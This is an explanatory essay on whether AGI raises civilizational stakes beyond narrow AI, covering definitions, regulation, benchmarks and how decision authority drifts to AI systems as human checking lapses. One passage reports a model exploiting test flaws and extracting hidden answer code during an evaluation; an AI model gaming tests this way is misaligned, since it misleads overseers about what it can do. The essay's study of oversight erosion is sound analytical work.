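# How artificial general intelligence and narrow AI differ in what they put at stake for civilization

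## The claim and the terms it rests on

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that handles tasks that would otherwise take human judgement, such as recognising a face, translating a letter or choosing a price. For most of the field's history, engineers built it for one job at a time. Companies now also sell systems that handle many unrelated jobs, and some openly aim to build machines that could do nearly all human mental work. Many writers on AI policy believe that such machines would change civilization more deeply than single-purpose programs can. Others think that single-purpose programs already have effects of this kind, or that no line divides the two. The debate is confused partly because people use "general", "powerful", "autonomous" and "widely used" interchangeably.

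### Narrow and general systems

A narrow AI system is built or trained for one task or a small family of tasks, like the program that sets the petrol price at a filling station. A general-purpose system competently performs a wide range of unrelated tasks without being rebuilt for each. For example, a chatbot can draft a complaint to a landlord and then correct a spreadsheet.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a general-purpose system that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. It is like an office temp who could work at any desk in the building, accounts on Monday and contracts on Tuesday, and do as well as the regular staff. Definitions differ on how much work the system must cover and how well (the definition in a Mint commentary covers "any human cognitive task"), so a claim about AGI can depend on which definition the speaker has in mind.

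Generality refers only to the range of tasks a system can do. Capability is how well it does a given task, and a chess program can beat every living player but do nothing else. Autonomy is how far a system chooses and carries out steps without a person approving them. A spam filter that deletes mail without approval is highly autonomous within its one task. Deployment is how many people and places use the system. A chatbot that runs on one researcher's laptop may be very general, not very capable and hardly deployed at all.

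### What counts as a civilizational transition

A civilizational transition is a change in how societies produce, decide and hold power, on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. For example, most households in a farming village helped grow the grain for their bread, while most people in an industrial country buy bread with wages from an unrelated job.

The comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions entered the AI debate largely through Holden Karnofsky of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, who used it in 2016 to define "transformative AI". The phrase then spread to consultancies and governments, which applied it to almost any change in business. To make the term more precise, *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2022) separates three levels of transformation. All three require "practically irreversible"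 change, meaning change that no motivated group could reverse with the will, knowledge and resources available at the time. A technology can cause such change by making people depend on it. Removing electricity now, for example, would probably kill a great many people, because hospitals and trade run on it. A technology can also change incentives permanently, as nuclear weapons did for great powers. The three levels differ in breadth (how many aspects of life change) and extremity (how large the change is).

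| Level | What changes for good | Historical analogue | AI that might lead there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Mainly one domain, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons | Wider use of existing surveillance tools; autonomous weapons such as drone swarms |
| Transformative | Most important aspects of life, usually with a pervasive rise in productivity | Electricity, the internal combustion engine | Practical language interfaces; programs that learn to make decisions from stored data |
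| Radically transformative | The same range of life, but so strongly that measures of human progress and well-being shift, or long-settled trends reverse | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | Systems that, singly or together, perform most economically relevant tasks |

Under this scheme, a technology can transform a society without being general. Nuclear weapons, for example, have few uses but permanently changed warfare. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also argue that even radical change does not require a single machine with human-level intelligence, because many separate services might together cover most tasks. They add that there is no agreed historical case of one technology producing radical change alone; the industrial revolution came from a cluster of inventions and the social conditions around them.

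"Breadth" in these levels describes a technology's effect on society, whatever the machine's design. A dynamo does one thing, but the electricity it generates is used in every room of a house. The levels therefore cannot show whether a civilizational transition requires AGI, but they do rule out inferring that an AI must be general because it would change everything. The boundaries between the levels are also imprecise, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone concede that judgements about which AI would reach which level are subjective and uncertain.

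### Accident, misuse and structure

Much early writing on AI risk divided it into accidents, in which a system behaves in ways nobody intended, and misuse, in which somebody uses it for an unethical purpose. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) argues that this division leaves out structure, meaning how a technology reshapes the situation in which people compete and choose. On one contested account of 1914, Europe's interlocking railway timetables helped to spread the war by forcing governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilization, although the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. Structure can also lie behind an apparent accident. An Uber self-driving car that killed a person in 2018 had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off its emergency brake. They were under pressure to impress a new chief executive and feared that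 over-sensitive braking would make the car look bad beside its competitors. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare structural risks to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set it off. Their test is whether the danger would remain if one person had behaved differently.

A structural effect is a change in incentives, institutions or the distribution of power, as distinct from the harm of one accident or one misuse. For example, when a few office workers start answering email at night, colleagues who don't may soon look slow, even though nothing has malfunctioned and no one meant any harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It classes effects on the labour market and human autonomy as systemic, and loss of control as a malfunction. The Uber case is a reason to treat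 such categories with caution, since commercial pressure can produce a malfunction.

Structural effects matter to the comparison because the case for AGI's special importance rests mostly on them. But even a very narrow technology, such as the railway, can have them.

### The argument and two replies

The argument that AGI belongs in a different class from narrow AI comes apart into three claims:

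1. AGI would change who decides. Decision rights are the recognized or practical power to settle a question and make the answer stick. A narrow program takes over one decision and leaves people in charge of those around it, including the decision to stop using the program. A system competent at most cognitive work could take over the neighbouring decisions too, and the checking. People might then keep the formal right to decide while losing effective control.
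2. AGI would change how much one system can do. The scale of action is the number of decisions or acts that a system performs, how fast, and in how many domains. If copies of one system worked in banks, hospitals and ministries at once, a single flaw (or a single owner's purpose) could show up in all of them.
3. AGI would change whether people can go back. Reversibility is how far, how fast and at what cost they can undo a change. Once a society has let its own skills lapse and rebuilt its institutions around the machines, the price of undoing this may be more than anyone can pay.

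Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the rest. For example, an AGI could act everywhere at once and still answer to people who can switch it off. But the claim about going back depends on the others, because handing over many decisions in many places would make a return difficult.

The worries behind the claims are common in the academic literature. Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 86 documents from an initial 1,781 and identified 13 categories of large-scale risk, including control, power and irreversible change. They did not assess whether these risks are plausible, so the list shows only that scholars are concerned about them.

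One reply accepts the effects but denies that they require AGI. Narrow systems in thousands of places already make decisions that people used to make, and some of the results look hard to undo. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think that wider use of existing surveillance technology could irreversibly change policing and the powers of the state, and that whether it does depends more on politics than on technology. If that is right, a defender of the three claims has to name something that AGI adds, because pointing to a frightening outcome is not enough.

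The other reply is that no threshold exists. Range, skill and adoption all grow by degrees, so there may be no moment at which a society crosses from the narrow kind of stakes to the general kind. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar objection, and history gives it some support. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) examines writing, the printing press, the Black Death, the Columbian Exchange, the industrial revolution, nuclear weapons and the internet. It finds no strict singularity among them, meaning a break after which familiar laws and institutions stopped working. Societies eventually absorbed each shock. Makrehchi expects AI's typical effects to be governable too, but thinks its worst cases may have no precedent. Absorbing a change is also different from reversing it, since governments adapted to printing without getting rid of it.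 This record is therefore evidence against sudden rupture, but it has little bearing on the claim about reversibility.

### Varying breadth alone

Real AI systems differ from each other in several ways at once, so it is easy to credit generality with an effect that something else caused. To avoid this, a comparison should hold capability, autonomy and deployment fixed and vary only breadth.

The European Union's AI Act gives a reason to keep the factors apart, and also an example of how they merge. According to Recital 110, which Uuk and colleagues quote, systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities and reach, and its level of autonomy and access to tools also influence them. Yet the Act's definition of systemic risk covers only the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, so a narrow program cannot pose a systemic risk in that sense, however much harm it does to a country.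 Because the definition excludes narrow programs, a count of systemic risks based on it cannot show whether generality causes them.

Fuel pricing shows how the rule applies. Pricing software became widely available to German filling stations in 2017, and Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied its effects in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. They had no direct record of which stations adopted it, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in pricing behaviour. Because stations that choose such software may differ from the rest, they used adoption by the brand's headquarters to help isolate the software's own effect. Margins rose only at stations with competitors nearby. Where two or three stations shared a market, margins rose only if all of them had adopted. This pattern suggests that software built only to set prices weakened competition, which is a structural effect.

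One example of a general agent is Luna, an AI agent that has run a shop in San Francisco for the startup Andon Labs since April 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that the company gave Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, and that Luna picked the stock, set the prices and hired the staff. Luna also handles banking, accounting and rotas, according to *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), an article in the German retail trade publication etailment.

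The pricing software has had a far larger effect on the world than the shop's AI, Luna, but this doesn't show that narrowness makes a system more consequential, because the two also differ in deployment and capability. The software was used across a national market, while Luna ran one shop. For agents like Luna, at least, breadth has also come with some loss of competence. After five months, etailment reports, little more than $60,000 of the budget was left, and the shop had taken in around $20,000, about as much as the AI itself had cost. Andon Labs had also stepped in several times because Luna did not reliably follow labour law. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that the company's co-founder Lukas Petersson, when asked at a business conference how such agents handle complexity, said they do best in simple operations.

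Autonomy differs too, though less obviously. Petersson describes his businesses as having no human decision-makers, but in Stan's account of Luna's first dismissal, people took part in the decision. A worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and Luna had stopped applying an attendance policy it had written months before. Staff at Andon Labs told Luna to look up the policy and judge whether the shop should keep the worker. Luna advised dismissal only after this prompt, and people at the company reviewed the advice and acted on it. A pricing program that posts its price without asking anyone has more autonomy over that price than Luna had over the dismissal.

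Two versions of a hypothetical chain of filling stations show how the rule applies. In one, a pricing program sets the price of fuel. In the other, a general agent sets it equally well, with the same freedom and at the same stations, and also runs purchasing, hiring and legal work. Drivers pay the same in both, so the higher margins can't be attributed to generality. But the people at the company could be in a different position. A manager with a pricing program still hires, buys and reads the contracts, and can take pricing back by filling one job. With the agent, a bad forecast of demand may affect fuel orders and staffing together, and switching the agent off leaves four jobs to fill when the people who knew how to do them may have left. These predictions correspond to the three claims, but they can't be tested with the German data or with one shop in San Francisco.

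Even this pair differs in more than generality, because the chain with the agent has handed over more work. A stricter comparison gives the other chain four narrow programs, one for each function. If its managers end up just as dependent and find it just as hard to go back, the cause is the amount of delegation rather than generality. Only the remaining differences can be attributed to generality, such as one flaw common to all four functions or the ability to take on a fifth that nobody had planned for.

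In practice, the factors also affect one another. An agent that cannot read a lease has to stop and ask a person, while one that can read it may carry on, so greater breadth can lead to greater autonomy. Greater breadth can also increase deployment, if one broad system is cheaper to install than four narrow ones. In such cases breadth affects the stakes indirectly, and a limit on autonomy could block the effect without making the system less general.

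## What makes a system general

Isolating the effect of breadth requires a way to judge how broad a system is. Researchers have proposed several, but they disagree about whether the definition of AGI should include autonomy and about whose abilities a machine has to match.

### Breadth, competence and autonomy

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre reads the letters A-G-I as three separate properties: autonomy, generality (including the ability to adapt to new tasks) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). Luna, the shop-running agent, handles a range of tasks with a good deal of autonomy but often falls short on competence. Aguirre thinks that only humans so far combine all three properties at a high level. He sees the combination as the main source of both AI's value and its danger, and wants governments to keep companies from building systems that have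 it.

If an AGI is autonomous by definition, the claim that AGI would change who decides is also partly true by definition, and we learn little about breadth from it. Aguirre also requires a "full" AGI to perform essentially all human cognitive tasks at least as well as top experts, and he points out that no single person can do this.

Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, in *Levels of AGI* (2023), grade a system by how well it performs and by whether it is narrow or general. As Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the scheme in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), a general system is "competent" if it does as well as the median skilled adult on most tasks, "expert" if it reaches the 90th percentile, "virtuoso" if it reaches the 99th, and "superhuman" if it outperforms everybody. AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players, counts as virtuoso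 narrow AI, while the leading chatbots of 2024 reach only "emerging AGI", the first general level. A system can therefore be general without being very good at anything. Morris and colleagues leave autonomy out of the definition and put it on a separate scale, from a tool that a person fully controls to an independent agent. They treat it partly as a choice about how to use a system.

According to the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the grid has only two columns for breadth. They propose five levels of generality, based on how many tasks an agent masters and how varied those tasks are. They note that generality alone does not transform a society; a technology must also keep improving, spread through the economy and prompt complementary inventions.

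### Scoring a machine against an educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a ...". To measure this, the paper uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from about a century of statistical work on test results. The paper divides general intelligence into ten equally weighted components and tests AI systems with tasks adapted from psychological tests for people. A system that scores 100% counts as AGI.

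| Component (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

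The total more than doubled between the two OpenAI models, but the score for storing new memories stayed at zero. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to amnesia, because the model has to relearn its situation in every conversation. They warn that the total can mislead, since a system could score 90% and still be badly impaired if the missing 10% were memory. They also acknowledge that equal weighting is one reasonable choice among several.

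The score has little to do with money or jobs. It leaves out physical skills and specialized professional knowledge, and Hendrycks and colleagues do not offer it as a forecast of automation. They reject the definition that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly used, an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit, because the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that Hendrycks and colleagues don't state whether performing well when prompted is enough, so the role of autonomy is unclear here too.

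Hendrycks and colleagues also list other kinds of AI that may come before or after AGI. One could design a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, and another could run complex cyberattacks on power grids. Neither has to match an educated adult across ten components, so an AI that is competent in only one dangerous field can still create high stakes.

### Checking a chess computer and trusting a general system

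Breadth also affects how engineers can check a system. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on AI risk, explained why in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014). They used the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers could not predict its moves. They could not have written down a good move for every possible position, and a machine that copied their choices would have played no better than they did. But they knew exactly what winning meant, so they could check whether the moves tended to lead to a win.

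A general system may act in many fields and face problems that its makers never imagined, so they can't test it on each one in advance. It must also meet a much looser standard than checkmate in chess, such as acting only in ways whose consequences do not harm people. Whether an action meets that standard depends on events far beyond the machine. Bostrom and Yudkowsky conclude that engineers would have to verify how the system weighs consequences, and that checking samples of its output would not be enough.

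Aguirre makes the same distinction in terms of predictability. A chess program may make a move that nobody expected, but it will only play chess. With a general-purpose system, people may fail to predict the results, the kinds of things it will do, and the fields it will work in. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-4 largely to predict text, and the model picked up abilities that its trainers had not planned.

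This argument is good, but it proves less than it may seem to. The German fuel-pricing software would have passed a test of its pricing skill, because margins rose, but no such test would have measured the damage to competition. Checking that a narrow system does its task doesn't show what happens when thousands of businesses use it. A hospital that uses a general model only to transcribe dictation, meanwhile, can check the transcripts. The need for trust therefore grows with the range of situations in which people let a system act. Breadth matters because it makes it possible to let a system act in many situations, and because a general agent that goes wrong can take actions outside the job it was given.

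### Where the law draws the line

Laws need a test that a company can apply before it sells a product. The European Union's AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can form part of many different products. Because "significant" and "wide" are open to interpretation, the European Commission added a numerical threshold in guidelines published in July 2025. Under these guidelines, a model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video.

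The Commission treats this as a rule of thumb and gives examples of models that fall outside the definition even when they exceed the number, such as those that only transcribe speech, play chess or video games, or simulate the weather. Such a model may have required a great deal of computation, but it can do only a narrow set of things.

A second threshold applies only to models that are already general-purpose. If such a model was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that it has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk, and the company takes on extra duties to assess and reduce that risk. The company can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

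The amount of computation used to train a system is only a rough guide to how broad its abilities are, because a narrow system can take as much computation to train as a broad one. The Commission's exclusions correct the worst errors this causes, but regulators still have to decide what counts as a wide range of tasks.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but it set the threshold a thousand times lower, at 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. These models are narrow, but their threshold was lower because of the danger of their subject, since a model that helps design vaccines might also help somebody design a virus. The order thus treated some narrow models as potentially dangerous, whereas the European category of systemic risk applies only to general-purpose models.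 President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

### Two scores for one model

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. People can solve all of them, but they have to work out what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win. ARC Prize, the organization behind the games, defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, so the games test learning rather than knowledge.

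OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for it, 62.7% and 99.9%. The model was the same both times, but it ran in a different harness, the software that controls a model's inputs, memory and tools. The lower score comes from ARC Prize's standard harness, which gives every company's model the same minimal interface and leaves the model to decide which notes to keep. The higher score comes from an adapter that uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations, so that the model can build on earlier work.

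Memory seems to explain most of the gap. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even when ARC Prize set its reasoning effort to "none". TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that this is 34 points higher than Astra's score at maximum effort in the standard harness. OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so it had to work out the game afresh each time. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

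The test measures the ability to learn a new game, and on this evidence a large part of that ability belongs to the model and its memory together. This weakens the alternative reading, that the model was general all along and the standard harness hid it, as wiping a good card player's memory after each trick would hide her skill. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for arrangements in which a system uses a strength to cover for a weakness. In their example, engineers give a model a very large working memory to make up for its lack of long-term storage, but this becomes expensive and fails on tasks that take days or weeks. The near-perfect score on self-contained games can't show whether the same workaround would last through a month of office work.

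The model also improved a great deal. According to TNW, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness, while the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8%. But the harness matters to anyone regulating generality. The AI Act's thresholds are based on the computation used in training, so they don't distinguish between Astra's two runs, although one system learned far better than the other.

### How long a task, and how many kinds

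METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks and estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. This "time horizon" has doubled about every four months in recent years. In May 2026 METR put the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

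The result of METR's (2026) June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol also depended heavily on how its staff treated cheating. Sol exploited flaws in the tests more often than any public model METR had tried in the same harness, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. A model that cheats may be very capable, but its score doesn't show whether it can do the task.

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a new round of METR's evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warned that capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. The models did worse on the judgement tasks. METR asked them to design new evaluations, and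 its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam thinks projections from METR's chart greatly overstate what AI does in real research. He cites OpenAI data showing that the length of real internal tasks AI completed with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the projections implied. He attributes the gap to benchmarks that favour tidy tasks with a clear right answer.

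Even a perfect time horizon would be weak evidence of breadth, because METR built its earlier suite from software tasks. A system that could only write code could have a very long time horizon. In November, the research firm SemiAnalysis came closer to testing range with GDPx, which covers 11 fields, including chip design, biology, finance and law, and allows up to eight hours per task. *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, an article on the Turkish technology site Tamindir, reports that the best system, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12% of the tasks and Astra 9.6%. Every model scored zero in law. SemiAnalysis thinks safety filters lowered some of the scores, and Astra comes first if the three fields where the filters intervened are left out. These systems will attempt work in almost any field, but they rarely complete long professional tasks successfully.

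### Claims that AGI has arrived

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters at the launch of Astra on 3 September 2026 that people may look back and decide that AGI was created "about this time", possibly with this model, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Three days later, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observes that neither man named a definition or a test, and that no test is generally accepted.

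OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". But Arthur Goldstuck reports in *AI is now superior to humans* that the company's launch page did not claim that Astra met this definition, and that Brockman told reporters AGI was a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Astra's result on GDPx counts against calling it AGI under the Charter's definition. ARC Prize also declined to call Astra an AGI, because ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and clear goals and do not capture the complexity of the real world.

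The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied to Huang with a list of ten varied tasks that he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. They would count success on at least eight as strong evidence of generality. Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada de la AGI* reports that Marcus estimated Astra might manage one or two. The list is one of many proposed tests of generality.

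Others judged current AI by different standards and reached different verdicts. Ethan Mollick, in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. He calls Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI by that definition, but notes that the definition leaves out most actual jobs. In November, Elon Musk announced that superintelligence had arrived. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* reports that the AI researcher Yann LeCun answered that cars still cannot drive themselves in all conditions. His objection would not count under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which excludes motor skills.

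AGI Society also argues that achievements by several models do not show that any one of them is general. Within days of the launch, for example, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics, but a more capable internal model had produced it.

### If generality is only a matter of degree

Disagreement over whether a single product counts as AGI leads some people to suspect that the concept is empty. Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues this in *The Myth of AGI*. He says that nobody has identified a property of unlimited generality that a machine could acquire, and that people who fear AGI also credit machines with human motives and with power that calculation alone does not bring.

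*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) points out that psychologists have a definition of general intelligence, although AI researchers mostly ignore it. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the shared factor *g*. This definition answers the objection that the phrase is meaningless, but it doesn't show that machines have anything similar. GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics and zero in memory storage, which would be an odd combination for an educated adult. Mueller's objection is strong against unlimited generality and against announcements without a definition. It is much weaker against counting the tasks a system can do competently, because that number is real even if people disagree about how to count.

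Aguirre accepts that his categories are points on a continuous scale. The argument that AGI raises the stakes can still hold, because each of its three claims can be stated as a matter of degree. The more tasks a system handles well, the more related decisions people can pass to it, the more places one flaw can reach, and the more skills people may let lapse. The argument doesn't require a date on which AGI arrives, just as a country can levy a wealth tax without a theory of exactly when a person becomes rich.

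Supporters of the version without a threshold can't say that every system on one side of a line is safe, or that nothing serious will happen until AGI comes. They also have to show that added breadth changes the stakes, which won't be true of every added task. A program that sets fuel prices could learn to design the price signs and become slightly more general without changing anything important. But if it learns to audit its own prices, the company may stop paying a person to check them.

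## How authority over decisions passes to a system

A manager whose contract gives her the right to set fuel prices can overrule a pricing program even after she stops checking it. But if she approves every price without looking, the program determines what drivers pay. In the 1990s, economists described this gap between having the right to decide and actually deciding, in a theory about bosses and their staff.

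### The right to decide and real control

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Shareholders have formal authority over a company's board, for example, but top executives may dominate the board, and they in turn often rubber-stamp what their divisions propose. The difference comes from information. A boss can always reverse a subordinate's choice, but she will leave it alone if the subordinate knows much more than she does and their aims roughly agree.

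The model has a boss, a subordinate and several possible projects that look identical until somebody investigates. Some projects are so bad that a person who knows nothing about them would rather do nothing than pick blindly. The boss learns what all the projects are worth with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e. Aghion and Tirole had human employees in mind, but an AI system can take the subordinate's place. There are then three possible outcomes:

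- The person is informed and picks the project she likes best, whatever the system recommends. This happens with probability E.
- Only the system is informed. The person approves its proposal, because she expects to gain something from it and can't find anything better herself. This happens with probability (1−E)e.
- Neither is informed, and nothing happens.

If a manager knows her trade well (E = 0.8) and has a weak system (e = 0.3), the system in effect decides in 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of cases. If she is too busy to learn much (E = 0.2) and has a strong system (e = 0.95), it decides in 0.8 × 0.95 = 76% of cases, even though her formal authority is the same.

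She may be quite happy with this. Let B be the value to her of her best choice, and α the share of B that she receives when the system chooses. Ignoring the cost of her time, she can expect EB + (1−E)eαB. If α is 0.9, that is 0.854B with the weak system and 0.884B with the strong one, so she gets slightly more for less work. But she now depends heavily on α. If α is really only 0.5, she gets 0.83B with the weak system and 0.58B with the strong one. Because she seldom looks, she may take a long time to find out.

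### Why people stop checking

Aghion and Tirole assume that a boss keeps learning about a decision until the burden of further effort equals its expected benefit. E is the probability that she learns enough to choose for herself, e is the probability that the system learns enough to choose, and α is the probability that the system's preferred choice is also hers. Choosing for herself gives her B, while leaving the matter to the system gives her eαB on average, so an increase in E is worth B(1−eα) per unit. With α at 0.9, raising e from 0.3 to 0.95 cuts this marginal gain from 0.73B to 0.145B, which removes about four-fifths of her reward for staying informed.

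This calculation assumes that the person and the system investigate at the same time, but an office worker who clicks "approve" or "reject" investigates only after the system has made a proposal. In that version of the model, the gain from checking is B(1−α), or 0.1B in the example, however good the system is at finding proposals. A rise in trust is therefore enough to reduce checking. Urgency also reduces it. The sooner a project will be out of date, the less time the boss spends investigating before she approves it, and if α is high enough she doesn't investigate at all.

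A boss with many subordinates also has less attention for each. In Aghion and Tirole's formula, the total attention that is best for the boss to give stays the same as the number of subordinates grows, provided that e, the probability that each subordinate is informed, doesn't change. So a manager who would be informed about one function with probability 0.8 is informed about each of four with probability 0.2. If e is 0.95, the share of decisions that the system in effect makes rises from 19% to 76%, although the system hasn't improved. Gans (2017), in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, applies similar reasoning to machines and suggests that real authority may pass to them if human judgement gets worse as people monitor more environments.

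As with the two chains of filling stations, the cause is the amount of delegation, because four narrow programs would spread her attention as thinly as one general agent would.

Aghion and Tirole think that a firm benefits from slightly overloading its bosses, because staff show more initiative when nobody has time to overrule them. Software doesn't need that encouragement, so this benefit disappears when a system replaces the subordinate. But the people who work alongside the system still need a reason to make an effort.

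### Who should have the last word

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapt the model to an employer who must give the final decision to either an employee or an AI. Investigating takes effort for the employee but not for the AI. The employee works harder when the decision is his, because his work is often pointless if the AI can overrule him, and he is then tempted to "fall asleep at the wheel". A more capable AI reduces his effort in either case.

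This can leave the employer worse off than if she had never bought the AI. In the simplest version of the model, an employee working alone always finds the option he likes best, which is worth, say, 0.9B to the employer. She then brings in an AI that finds her best option half the time, and gives it the last word. The employee halves his effort, which halves his chance of finding anything. On average, she gets 0.5B from the AI's successes and 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9B = 0.225B from the employee's, a total of 0.725B. The AI would have to succeed about 89% of the time for her to break even.

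Athey and colleagues conclude that an employer may prefer a less reliable AI than she could have, to keep her employee alert. She may even want an "antagonistic" AI, biased towards options the employee dislikes, so that he works harder to avoid them. But if the AI is nearly perfect, she should let it make the final decision and aim to replace the employee.

The paper is purely theoretical, and it assumes the employer knows how capable the AI is before she assigns authority. That is plausible for a program that ranks job applicants, since she can compare its rankings with how the people she hires later perform. If a system works in fields she doesn't understand, she may know as little about its capability as she does about its decisions.

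### How much freedom people give AI agents

Some of the best data on how people hand decisions to a system comes from Claude Code, a coding agent that edits files and runs commands. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published by the agent's maker, Anthropic, reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people with around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Most of the data covers software work.

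Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the stretch between the agent starting work and stopping.) Anthropic takes this as a sign that they had changed how they supervised the agent, not stopped supervising it. Aghion and Tirole call a similar arrangement "contingent delegation": the subordinate goes ahead without asking, and the boss steps in later if letting him continue would do more harm than stopping him. This is reasonable if the boss notices the harm in time and can still stop it. The number of interruptions doesn't show whether users caught the mistakes that mattered.

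The agent's median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but turns at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between autumn 2025 and January 2026. They grew steadily, without jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic doubts that greater capability is the only cause. Users may have come to trust the agent more and given it harder work. This is an example of autonomy growing partly on its own, since the agent's range of tasks needn't have widened.

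Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives stronger evidence that approval can become a formality. Users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Nearly all of those requests may have been harmless, so Anthropic also hired 1,053 people for a coding study and showed each of them one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary requests. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

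These testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so B in the model was very small for them. Someone guarding her own company's records might do better. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to replace manual approval with an automated check called "auto mode". The check blocked 89% of the same commands. It became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August, and in October the company announced that it would make it the default in most of its other Claude apps. For these users, a second system now decides which of the first system's actions go ahead, although they keep the formal authority because they can switch it off.

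Users were much more careful with plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code proposed for a whole piece of work. The model would predict this, because more is at stake in a plan than in a single command and people are more likely to disagree with it. The rejection rate also suggests that people may lose control of the individual steps while still controlling the direction of the work.

A bank that counts approvals may therefore misjudge how autonomous its agents are. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends tracking how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal, and inserting harmless but wrong proposals to see which reviewers notice. These checks in effect measure E.

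### Open and bounded mandates

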